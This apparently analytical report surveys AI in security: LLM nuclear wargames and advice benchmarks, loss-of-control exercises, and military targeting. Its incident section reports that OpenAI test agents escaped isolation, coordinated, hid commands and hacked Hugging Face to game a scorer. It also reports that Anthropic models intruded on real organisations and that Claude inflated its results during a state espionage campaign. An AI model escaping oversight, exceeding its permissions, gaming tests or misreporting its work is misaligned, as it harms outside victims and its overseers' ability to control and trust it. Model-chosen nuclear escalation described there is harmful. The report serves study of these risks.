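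The game offered 21 actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so newer models did not resemble the experts more closely. The models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon select targets. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though these were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

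The models were poor substitutes for a varied group of people. Their simulated advisers rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told them to, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change what the team did. A government that used such a model to predict a rival cabinet would learn little about how the people in that cabinet affect its decisions.

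### Models in command of nuclear powers

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely modelled on the Cold War superpowers. One state had more nuclear weapons, and the other had a much larger army. Each pair of models played each other six times, and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

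On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both actions took effect at the same time. The models had 30 options, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Returning all forces to their starting positions scored 0, all-out conventional war scored 100, and a limited nuclear strike on a military target scored 450. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the scores.

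The side that chose the higher-scoring action usually gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. At nuclear levels, there was a 5% to 15% chance that an accident would push an action one to three steps higher, and only the side that took the action knew the increase was accidental.

| Model | Games in which it reached 450 or more | 850 or more | 1,000 | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
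|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

At least one side reached 450 in 95% of the games. Payne counts all of these games as ones in which a side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets on or near a battlefield. But two of the steps above 450 are threats to launch a much larger attack, so actual strikes may have been somewhat rarer. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents turned lesser actions by GPT-5.2 into all-out war twice.

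Payne examined 268 nuclear threats and strikes and found that the opponent de-escalated after only 25% of them, or 18% when the action scored 450 or more. Opponents counter-escalated more often than they complied. Models that were losing sometimes reduced the violence, but no model ever chose any of the eight concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action any model took was returning forces to their starting positions, which made up about 7% of all choices.

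GPT-5.2 escalated much further when the game had a deadline. Without one, it usually announced restraint and acted with restraint, and its opponents took advantage. The highest escalation level it reached in a typical game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. In one 20-turn game, it held back for 18 turns and then chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack. A safety test that stopped after ten turns would not have detected this change.

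Claude usually did what it announced when the stakes were low, but at nuclear levels it went further than it had announced in 60% to 70% of cases. When it played a copy of itself, each side considered the other highly credible, yet they reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and the game ended by the seventh. This single game is a counterexample to the idea, common in theories of deterrence, that believable threats are a source of stability.

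### Models as nuclear advisers

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked models to advise a government rather than lead one. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios, each with a fixed list of options and no correct answer. The researchers varied the country facing the decision and, in some scenarios, added sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models from American and Chinese companies each answered the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

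| Subject | Scenarios | What the models recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation in a crisis | 76 | A nuclear threat or strike in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of answers |
| Arms control | 25 | Cooperation in 28% (GLM) to 59% (ERNIE) of answers |
| Stopping another state's nuclear programme | 25 | Usually moderate intervention, and strong intervention in no more than 9% of answers |
| Building nuclear weapons of one's own | 25 | Against it in at least 99% of answers |

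A model's advice in a crisis was a poor guide to its advice on arms control. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis and never recommended a nuclear strike, but it rejected arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Gemini recommended no escalation in 58% of its crisis answers, more than any other model, yet it rejected arms control in 69% of cases.

The arms-control figures probably exaggerate the models' opposition, because the only choices were to cooperate or not. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a small sample of prompts, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers. Each time they proposed conditional cooperation, which is a reasonable answer for a state in an assurance game.

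The answers were also unstable. Models gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation prompts. The rate ranged from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike on some attempts and something milder on others. An official who asked only once could not tell whether the model would answer differently if asked again. Consistency does not make a model safe, however, since Gemini was the most consistent on these prompts and also recommended nuclear strikes most often, in 1.9% of answers.

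The country in the scenario mattered more than the added pressure. On average, models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% when advising Pakistan and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real policy, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. But *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* describes earlier tests of foreign-policy advice in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States, so the effect of a country's name may depend on the questions.

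### Where the two nuclear studies agree and differ

In both studies, models threatened nuclear attack much more readily than they chose all-out war. The models also differed greatly from one another, and pressure could make GPT-5.2 more willing to escalate. In the benchmark, adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear recommendations by 4.2 percentage points, while five of the eight models showed no significant change. The increase for GPT-5.2 was small compared with the effect of a deadline in Payne's games.

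The studies disagree most about whether models will use nuclear weapons. Every model in the benchmark recommended a nuclear strike in less than 2% of its crisis answers. Jensen and colleagues consider this consistent with the nuclear taboo, the strong norm against using such weapons that has held since 1945. Payne, however, concludes that the taboo did not stop the models he tested from using them.

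Part of the gap comes from counting games in one study and single answers in the other. Suppose each player has a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on any turn. In a two-player game of 16 turns, about the average length of Payne's games, the chance that at least one player does so is about 48%. Repetition can make nuclear use much more common per game than per turn, but it does not explain a figure of 95%.

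The rules of Payne's game probably explain much of the rest. Players could gain territory through bolder actions but could only lose it through concessions. Threats to destroy cities gained little unless someone had already crossed the 450 line, which gave players a reason to cross it. Gemini chose all-out war in a scenario in which both leaders were told that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. The models were partly responding to incentives Payne had written, so the results are better evidence of how they act when escalation is rewarded than of how often they would escalate in a real crisis.

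The benchmark has the opposite weakness, because a model's answers had no consequences and it never had to respond to a rival that had ignored its threat. Models could also choose not to escalate a crisis but could not offer concessions, so the benchmark cannot test Payne's finding that models refuse to make them.

### Objections to reading much into these games

Small changes in wording can alter a model's behaviour. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) used an invented crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. Jensen and colleagues report that rewording the prompt, or running it again, changed the models' decisions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a contest between two invented countries in which only the language of the prompt varied. Some models recommended a nuclear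 strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

This is a good objection to treating any one percentage as a fixed property of a model, but it is no reason to trust the models, because officials in a crisis will also phrase their questions in different ways. A model whose recommendation depends on the wording of the question is a risk, even if its average answer is moderate.

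The stakes are also imaginary. In the language experiment, several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but they all took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Launching in that game won the contest and destroyed an opponent that had no nuclear weapons. Models may behave differently when a prompt looks like a game.

Human wargames have the same problem, but human players can at least draw on real fears. Payne suggests that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that language models may lack it. Lamparth and colleagues mention that earlier attempts by the American military to replace human players with computer models led to more "rational" play and more nuclear use.

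Another objection is that models were trained on a great deal of writing about Cold War strategy and may be imitating it. Payne answers that his three models behaved very differently when given identical briefings. The briefings therefore did not determine the outcome, but each model could still have been imitating different parts of its training data. Imitation is a serious flaw if the aim is to understand how human leaders think, but it matters less when choosing an adviser, because imitated advice can be just as harmful.

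No government proposes to let a language model command nuclear forces. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the United States and China said so together in 2024. Payne's games, in which models play the leaders, are therefore far from any announced policy. The benchmark is closer to how governments might use AI, since a model that summarises intelligence or drafts options can influence a human's decision, to a degree that depends on how people treat its advice.

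### How future officers use AI advice

People can trust a machine too much or too little, and either mistake can kill. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its quality justifies, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it even when it is good. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By the paper's account, the ship's computer system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

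Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received a recommendation, which might be wrong, from a supposed AI system or human analyst, and they could change their answer. The researchers told them whether the adviser had been tested extensively or was still in training.

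Cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as civilians. They also paid more attention to the adviser's record, changing 8.5% of their answers when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was not, compared with 11.7% and 11.4% for civilians. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to the cadets.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may help officers judge when to trust AI. Skill at the task is another possible explanation. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while civilians identified 52%, barely better than guessing, which gave the civilians good reason to take advice. Another difference is that the civilians took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI.

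The experiment is mildly encouraging about simple tasks that people can check themselves. Advice about nuclear threats is much harder to check, and people in a crisis would have no record of how an AI adviser performed in earlier nuclear wars. None of these studies tested whether an official becomes more willing to make a nuclear threat after a model recommends one.

### Officials facing an AI emergency

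RAND's exercises instead ask people to respond to a crisis that AI has caused. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten of these exercises, which involved 119 officials, analysts and other experts. The scenario included a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-designed virus.

In 2025, Smith and colleagues ran four exercises on a loss of control. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, including some who had held very senior posts, and most of the others were RAND analysts. They played the president's top security advisers in a meeting of about two hours. In the scenario, a cyberattack had taken over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were occurring around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible.

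Participants' approach to China depended on who or what they blamed for the attack. If China had launched it, they considered it an act of war and favoured moves to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, participants wanted a broad coalition that included China. If the cause was an AI system that had escaped human control, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the system from spreading.

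Participants did not think the United States could mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time. Uncertainty about further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive responses. Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attacker might have taken over. For other responses, participants wanted a much faster way to trace an AI attack to its source.

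In the second half of the exercise, set a week later, the players learned that independent AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide. A government that had already mobilised against China would have threatened a country it now needed as a partner. The same security motive could lead to confrontation or cooperation, depending on who had carried out the attack, which the players did not know when they first needed to act.

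Nobody played China's leaders, so the exercise did not test whether they would have accepted an offer to cooperate. An incident channel might help in the first hours if Beijing could use it to report that it was under the same attack. But American officials who already suspected China might dismiss the message as a trick unless they could check it.

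## Recorded attacks and accidents

The players in RAND's exercises had to respond to an AI attack before they knew who had launched it. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, was in the same position for several days. Cases like this show what AI systems have done on real networks, where the owners have not agreed to a test and the damage lasts.

### What a case report can establish

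One well-documented case proves that an attack or accident of that kind can happen, but not how often, because nobody knows how many others went unnoticed or unreported. It also cannot show how much difference AI made, because there is no comparison group of attackers who tried the same thing without it.

Most of the reports come from the company whose model caused the damage. That company holds the records and decides which to publish. It may be worried about a lawsuit, and a frightening story may also help it attract customers.

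Attacks are also hard to attribute. An AI company can see what a customer asks its model to do, but it needs other evidence to link that customer to a government. Companies and spy agencies seldom publish such evidence.

### A spying campaign that used AI for most of the work

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, a version of Anthropic's model that writes and runs software, against about 30 organisations in several countries. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

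Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins. If that means four or five, the success rate was about 15%. At one technology company, the operators had Claude search internal databases and sort the results by intelligence value. The group apparently passed its access to other teams for longer operations, so the victims may have kept losing information after Anthropic closed the accounts.

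Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed and volume of requests. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the plan. At the midpoints of those ranges, the person's review took about 4% of the working time. Anthropic's claim that the attack ran largely without human intervention is a fair description of the labour, but people chose the targets, approved the attacks and decided which data to take.

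Outsiders have good reason to be cautious about the report because it does not name the victims or explain how Anthropic linked the group to China. It also omits the technical traces, such as network addresses and file signatures, that other security teams would normally use to check such a claim.

Even if every fact is right, the 80% to 90% figure doesn't measure how much AI added to what the group could do. A skilled group might have broken into the same organisations by hand, more slowly or with more staff. Anthropic describes GTG-1002 as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and the group relied mostly on hacking tools that anyone can download. Anthropic's warning that less experienced groups could now run similar campaigns is therefore a prediction, although the later rise in models' scores on cyber tests makes it more plausible.

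According to the report, Claude often exaggerated its results. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check everything it told them. This may be the most believable part of the report, because a company that only wanted to advertise its model would probably have left it out. Anthropic does, however, use the case to urge security teams to adopt AI.

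In an earlier case, which Anthropic found in June 2025, people had still directed the intrusions closely. By September 2026 the company was tracking many more groups. Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software run by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, lists a misuse report that Anthropic published that month and attaches 37 GTG labels to it. The labels suggest that misuse is common enough to need systematic tracking, but they do not show how many of the groups succeeded or how much AI helped them.

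### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI used a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had disabled some safeguards, as is usual in such tests, and meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Some exercises were impossible because the flaw an agent had to use could not be exploited. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually stuck on one of these.

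At OpenAI's invitation, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. One agent acted as coordinator and sent the others hundreds of assignments. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

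The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they ran commands on 41 of the company's production machines, gained administrator access to a group of its servers, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also took credentials for its cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. On the way, they used a customer's account at another, unnamed company to store material and took over a machine that someone else was renting from the cloud provider Modal.

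The damage was modest for such deep access. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the intruder had altered the public models or datasets that other developers download. The company had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and its staff worked around the clock. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the company later found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test.

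Investigators disagree about what the agents were after. Hugging Face inferred from their actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions, according to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier 2026). Wijk and colleagues, who could also read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers but wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had got them. On this account, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. A government investigating an attack on its own systems would usually have evidence only of the agents' actions, as Hugging Face did.

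The outside inquiry also had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could cover and could remove any non-public information from their report. They say they noted anything important that OpenAI removed. They relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, though they call these agents often unreliable. In roughly 7% of those transcripts, the agents had disguised some of their own commands, though only on a small scale. Wijk and colleagues also admit that their concern not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their choices of wording.

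Even so, the evidence is much better than for GTG-1002. The victim, the developer and an outside team each wrote an account, and the accounts agree on the main events.

### Whether OpenAI lost control

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. In late May one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders shut down an internal system after finding that agents had taken it over, but cyber tests resumed two days later. American state officials complained in the Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that the company had never confirmed that its test environment was isolated.

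The agents had access to the internet from 8 July, but OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that they might have attacked Hugging Face. This fits the middle definition of loss of control, since the agents acted against their operators' intentions and nobody stopped them promptly, but it falls well short of the strict definition. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it stopped the tests, and by 25 July it had stopped all use of the model mainly responsible.

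On 19 July, after the earlier model had been stopped, agents running on a different model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own systems. A developer that stops a model may therefore also have to clean up after its agents, much as it would after a human intruder.

### How many other cases there have been

The Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests that day, and by the next day had found that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations. The models had been looking for hidden data in what their instructions described as a fictional scenario. According to Anthropic's figures, quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, six runs out of 141,006 were involved, and four of those affected the same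 organisation.

That is about one run in 23,500. At the same rate, a million such runs would lead to about 43 intrusions, so even a rare failure can affect outsiders regularly. Victims may not notice an intrusion either. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

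OpenAI's own search is much larger. CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that the company was searching roughly 50 petabytes of data. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) dates the count of more than 100 notified organizations to 26 September. METR has kept a separate list covering agents from several developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

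In November, California sued OpenAI. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* claims that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give the state full details. No court has yet tested these allegations. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the lawsuit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

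| Who counted | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, in public reports up to the lawsuit, according to California | Losses of control | 27 |
| METR | Agents that defied users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results | 44 |
| OpenAI, in its answers to investigators, according to California | Losses of control during testing | More than 80 |
| OpenAI, in notices sent by 26 September | Outside organisations warned about unauthorised activity | More than 100 |

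These figures are hard to compare because one incident can affect several organisations, while an agent that fakes a result may affect none outside the company. The gap between 27 and more than 80 matters most, because both figures concern OpenAI's losses of control. If California is right, anyone relying on public reports would have known of about a third of those losses.

### Why accidents in a company's tests concern governments

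Some of these agents reached foreign government systems. IBTimes UK lists Australian government websites among the incidents in California's complaint, which also alleges unauthorised access to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. A country's health records are an obvious target for spies, so officials who discovered such an intrusion could reasonably suspect a hostile state before they thought of an American company's test.

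The Hugging Face case shows how hard it can be to tell an accident from an attack. The company recognised early that an AI system was behind the intrusion, but it did not know which model it was or who was using it. It suspected either a commercial model whose safeguards had been bypassed or an open-weight model, and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

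OpenAI discovered the connection three days later, when it found Hugging Face credentials in files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the intrusion. After OpenAI publicly disclosed the connection, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

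That exchange was possible because the two companies were willing to compare evidence. Two rival governments would find this much harder. The victim would have to reveal what it had detected, and the other side would have to open a laboratory's records to show that a test had gone wrong. A state that had ordered an attack could also claim it was a failed test to avoid blame. An incident channel, such as the one the United States and China agreed to later in 2026, would not remove doubt about whether such a claim was true.

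Delay makes such misunderstandings more likely.

| Case | When it happened | When the AI company noticed | When it told those affected | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | By mid-September 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | During the next ten days | November 2025 |
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July 2026 | 19 to 20 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's tests | From April 2026 | 23 to 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |

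In the earliest of Anthropic's three cases, at least twelve weeks passed before the company tried to tell the victim. A foreign government also has to wait for the company to search its records, recognise what happened and decide whom to call. In the meantime, the government may leave a weakness unrepaired or blame the wrong country.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used its own computers to run GLM-5.2, the open Chinese model that AISI had tested. This gives states a security reason to want open models to remain available, which conflicts with the security reason for restricting them.

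### Recorded harm and predicted harm

The harm recorded in these cases consists mainly of stolen data, exposed credentials and repair costs. None involved a pathogen or a disabled nuclear deterrent. On 1 October OpenAI still considered the Hugging Face intrusion the most severe activity it had found by its own agents. The predictions concern much worse events. California's lawsuit raises the possibility of attacks on power grids, emergency services, hospitals and banks. RAND's players faced an AI attack that had killed 26 people, and Mitre warned the Senate about weapons of mass destruction.

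The damage was probably limited in part because the agents were searching for a better test score and needed to do only what that search required. They had enough control over some of Hugging Face's servers to change them, and a criminal with the same access could have destroyed data or demanded a ransom. The intrusion is therefore better evidence of what AI agents can reach than of how much damage a hostile user would do.

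Hugging Face runs a website that accepts files from the public, which gives an attacker more ways in than a well-separated control system would, so a breach there does not show that an attacker could black out a city. In Irregular's tests of Astra, no attack succeeded against a fully hardened target, which suggests that good defences still work. The organisations most at risk are those with weak defences and important duties, which in many countries include hospitals and local governments.

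A low count of visible harms is less reassuring about espionage than about accidents. If GTG-1002 took industrial secrets or government files, the victims might not feel the effects until years later, when a competitor copies a product or a negotiator already knows their position.

Even for accidents, the record is short. Suppose there have been 80 losses of control, none of them catastrophic. Even if each had independently carried about a 4% chance of catastrophe, there would still have been a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none. The true figure may be far lower, since most of the incidents were probably minor. But the calculation assumes that future agents will resemble past ones, and they are likely to be more capable.

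## AI in current wars and armed forces

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face exposed data, but armed forces use similar models in wars, where mistakes can kill people. The most detailed public account of frontier AI in combat comes from the American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Much of that account comes from the US military, its suppliers and unnamed officials, all of whom have reasons to make the technology sound effective.

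### From a satellite picture to a strike

The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir runs for the US Defense Department, puts intelligence and the tools for ordering an attack on one map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains the steps. Computer-vision models search satellite images and drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst checks the model's identification. Once a user selects a target, the software ranks the aircraft or weapons that could attack it, taking account of distance, fuel and time to strike. The user orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Before Maven, staff moved this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

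Maven also uses a language model to answer users' questions in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and propose courses of action. The model helps with paperwork too, such as checking which intelligence the United States may share with an ally. It has been Anthropic's Claude, because Anthropic was the first frontier company to put its models on the Department's classified networks.

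### What AI did in the war with Iran

Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, confirmed in March that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift through data, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). He said these tools could do hours or days of work in seconds, and that humans would always decide what to shoot and when. DefenseScoop pointed out that he did not name the tools. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that other senior officials named Maven and said it identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons.

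Claude's part is less certain. A federal appeals court said in an April order that the Department had used Claude "in connection with various military operations" since 2024, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). This does not establish what Claude did against Iran. People familiar with the work told the BBC that Claude and other language models in Maven helped identify possible targets and write one-page reports for superiors, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, rightly describes Claude's role in targeting as something journalists have reported.

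The sources for these numbers vary in quality. Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* reports that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, counted more than 13,000 targets struck by 9 April. An opinion article from the Kurdish outlet Rudaw repeats two more claims about speed.

| Effect | Earlier figure | Figure with AI | Who supplied the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
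| Targets struck on the first day | About a tenth as many | More than 1,000 | US Central Command for the count, CSIS for the comparison |
| Targets Maven could process in a day | Fewer than 100 | 5,000 | *The Washington Post*, according to Rudaw |
| Staff in a targeting team | More than 2,000, in the Iraq war | About 20, in exercises in 2023 and 2024 | An assessment of the exercises, quoted by CSIS |
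| Work to target 1,000 sites | 50 to 100 analysts for six months | One person for two weeks | Palantir's chief technology officer, according to Rudaw |

Palantir's claim implies that AI cut the labour by a factor of at least 650, far more than the other figures suggest. The comparison of targeting teams is the most useful because it shows how many people were needed for roughly the same performance, though one figure comes from an exercise and the other from a war.

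The first-day total is also a poor measure of the effect of AI alone. Over the next 40 days the United States struck about 300 targets a day, less than a third of the opening rate. Planners had probably prepared many of the first targets in advance, and the supply of aircraft and missiles limits any campaign, however fast the software is.

### More targets and less time to check them

A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If one officer approved them all, the approval would mean very little, but 50 officers sharing the work would each have 72 minutes per target. Central Command's count does not include how many people checked the targets, so it is not evidence for or against Cooper's assurance about human decisions.

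Striking more targets also leads to more mistaken strikes. If 2% of the targets on a list are mistakes, an army that strikes 100 targets hits two wrong ones, and an army that strikes 1,000 hits 20. The second army would have to cut its error rate to 0.2% to hit only two. None of the figures in the table measures errors.

On the first day of the war, a strike on a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. Klare cites a *New York Times* report that an ongoing American investigation had found the United States responsible. In March, Chatham House wrote that nobody had confirmed whether AI was involved. The strike therefore shows how deadly a targeting mistake can be, but it can't yet be attributed to AI.

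AI could also prevent such mistakes. In 2022, an executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to view one day of its images, so much of what armies collect goes unseen. Software that analyses all of it might detect children entering a building. Maven is also meant to show where civilians and friendly forces are. CSIS thinks Maven can speed up decisions without loss of judgement, but its evidence, some of it from unpublished Palantir documents, is about speed and staffing.

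People's ability to catch the software's mistakes depends partly on what they see. An analyst can compare a yellow box with the picture underneath, but a commander reading a one-page summary cannot easily tell what the model left out. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) warns that such tools speed up war dangerously, and cites the scholar Anthony King's argument that military AI is best understood through the organisation around it. His argument is useful here because commanders need somebody to record how often the software is wrong. Without that record, they cannot do what the West Point cadets in Kahn and colleagues' experiment did, which was to rely more on an adviser that had been well tested.

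### Gaza and Ukraine

According to Grenada Chronicle, several reports have confirmed that Israel relied heavily on AI in Gaza. In the best-known allegation, Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine +972 in 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and was wrong in about 10% of cases. If both figures were right, it would have marked roughly 3,700 people by mistake. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems only assisted analysts.

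GZERO Media's *How AI Is Being Used in the Iran War* calls the war in Ukraine the first drone war. AI matters most there in cheap weapons. An operator normally steers a small attack drone by radio while watching its camera. The enemy can jam the radio link, often in the last seconds, when the drone is low and close to its target. Guidance software lets the operator lock on to a vehicle from a distance, and the drone then follows it without a signal.

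AI guidance that works despite jamming makes drone attacks cheaper. Suppose a drone costs $500 and one in five hits its target, so each hit costs $2,500. If guidance raised the rate to three in five, a hit would cost about $830. Small states could then defend themselves against richer ones, as Ukraine has tried to do, but armed groups could also afford attacks that once required an air force. Operators may also be unable to call off a drone that jamming cannot stop.

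### The Defense Department against Anthropic

In 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, came into dispute with Anthropic over two limits on the use of Claude that it had accepted for about a year. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. In July 2025 the Department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

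That autumn the Department asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the Department to add similar wording to its AI contracts, and on 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it. If Amodei refused, the Department would label the company a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

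Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, one day before the war with Iran began, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced the label. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when writing existing law. Amodei accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

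The Department's case rested mainly on a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude that the contract allowed. That use was apparently in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues more generally that a company may decline the government's business, but that if it reserves control over lawful uses of a tool the military depends on, commanders cannot be sure the tool will work when they need it.

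Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Department had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. By then the Department had conceded that Anthropic could not access a model once the military had installed it, and that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She thought the government's conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close", and the government later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

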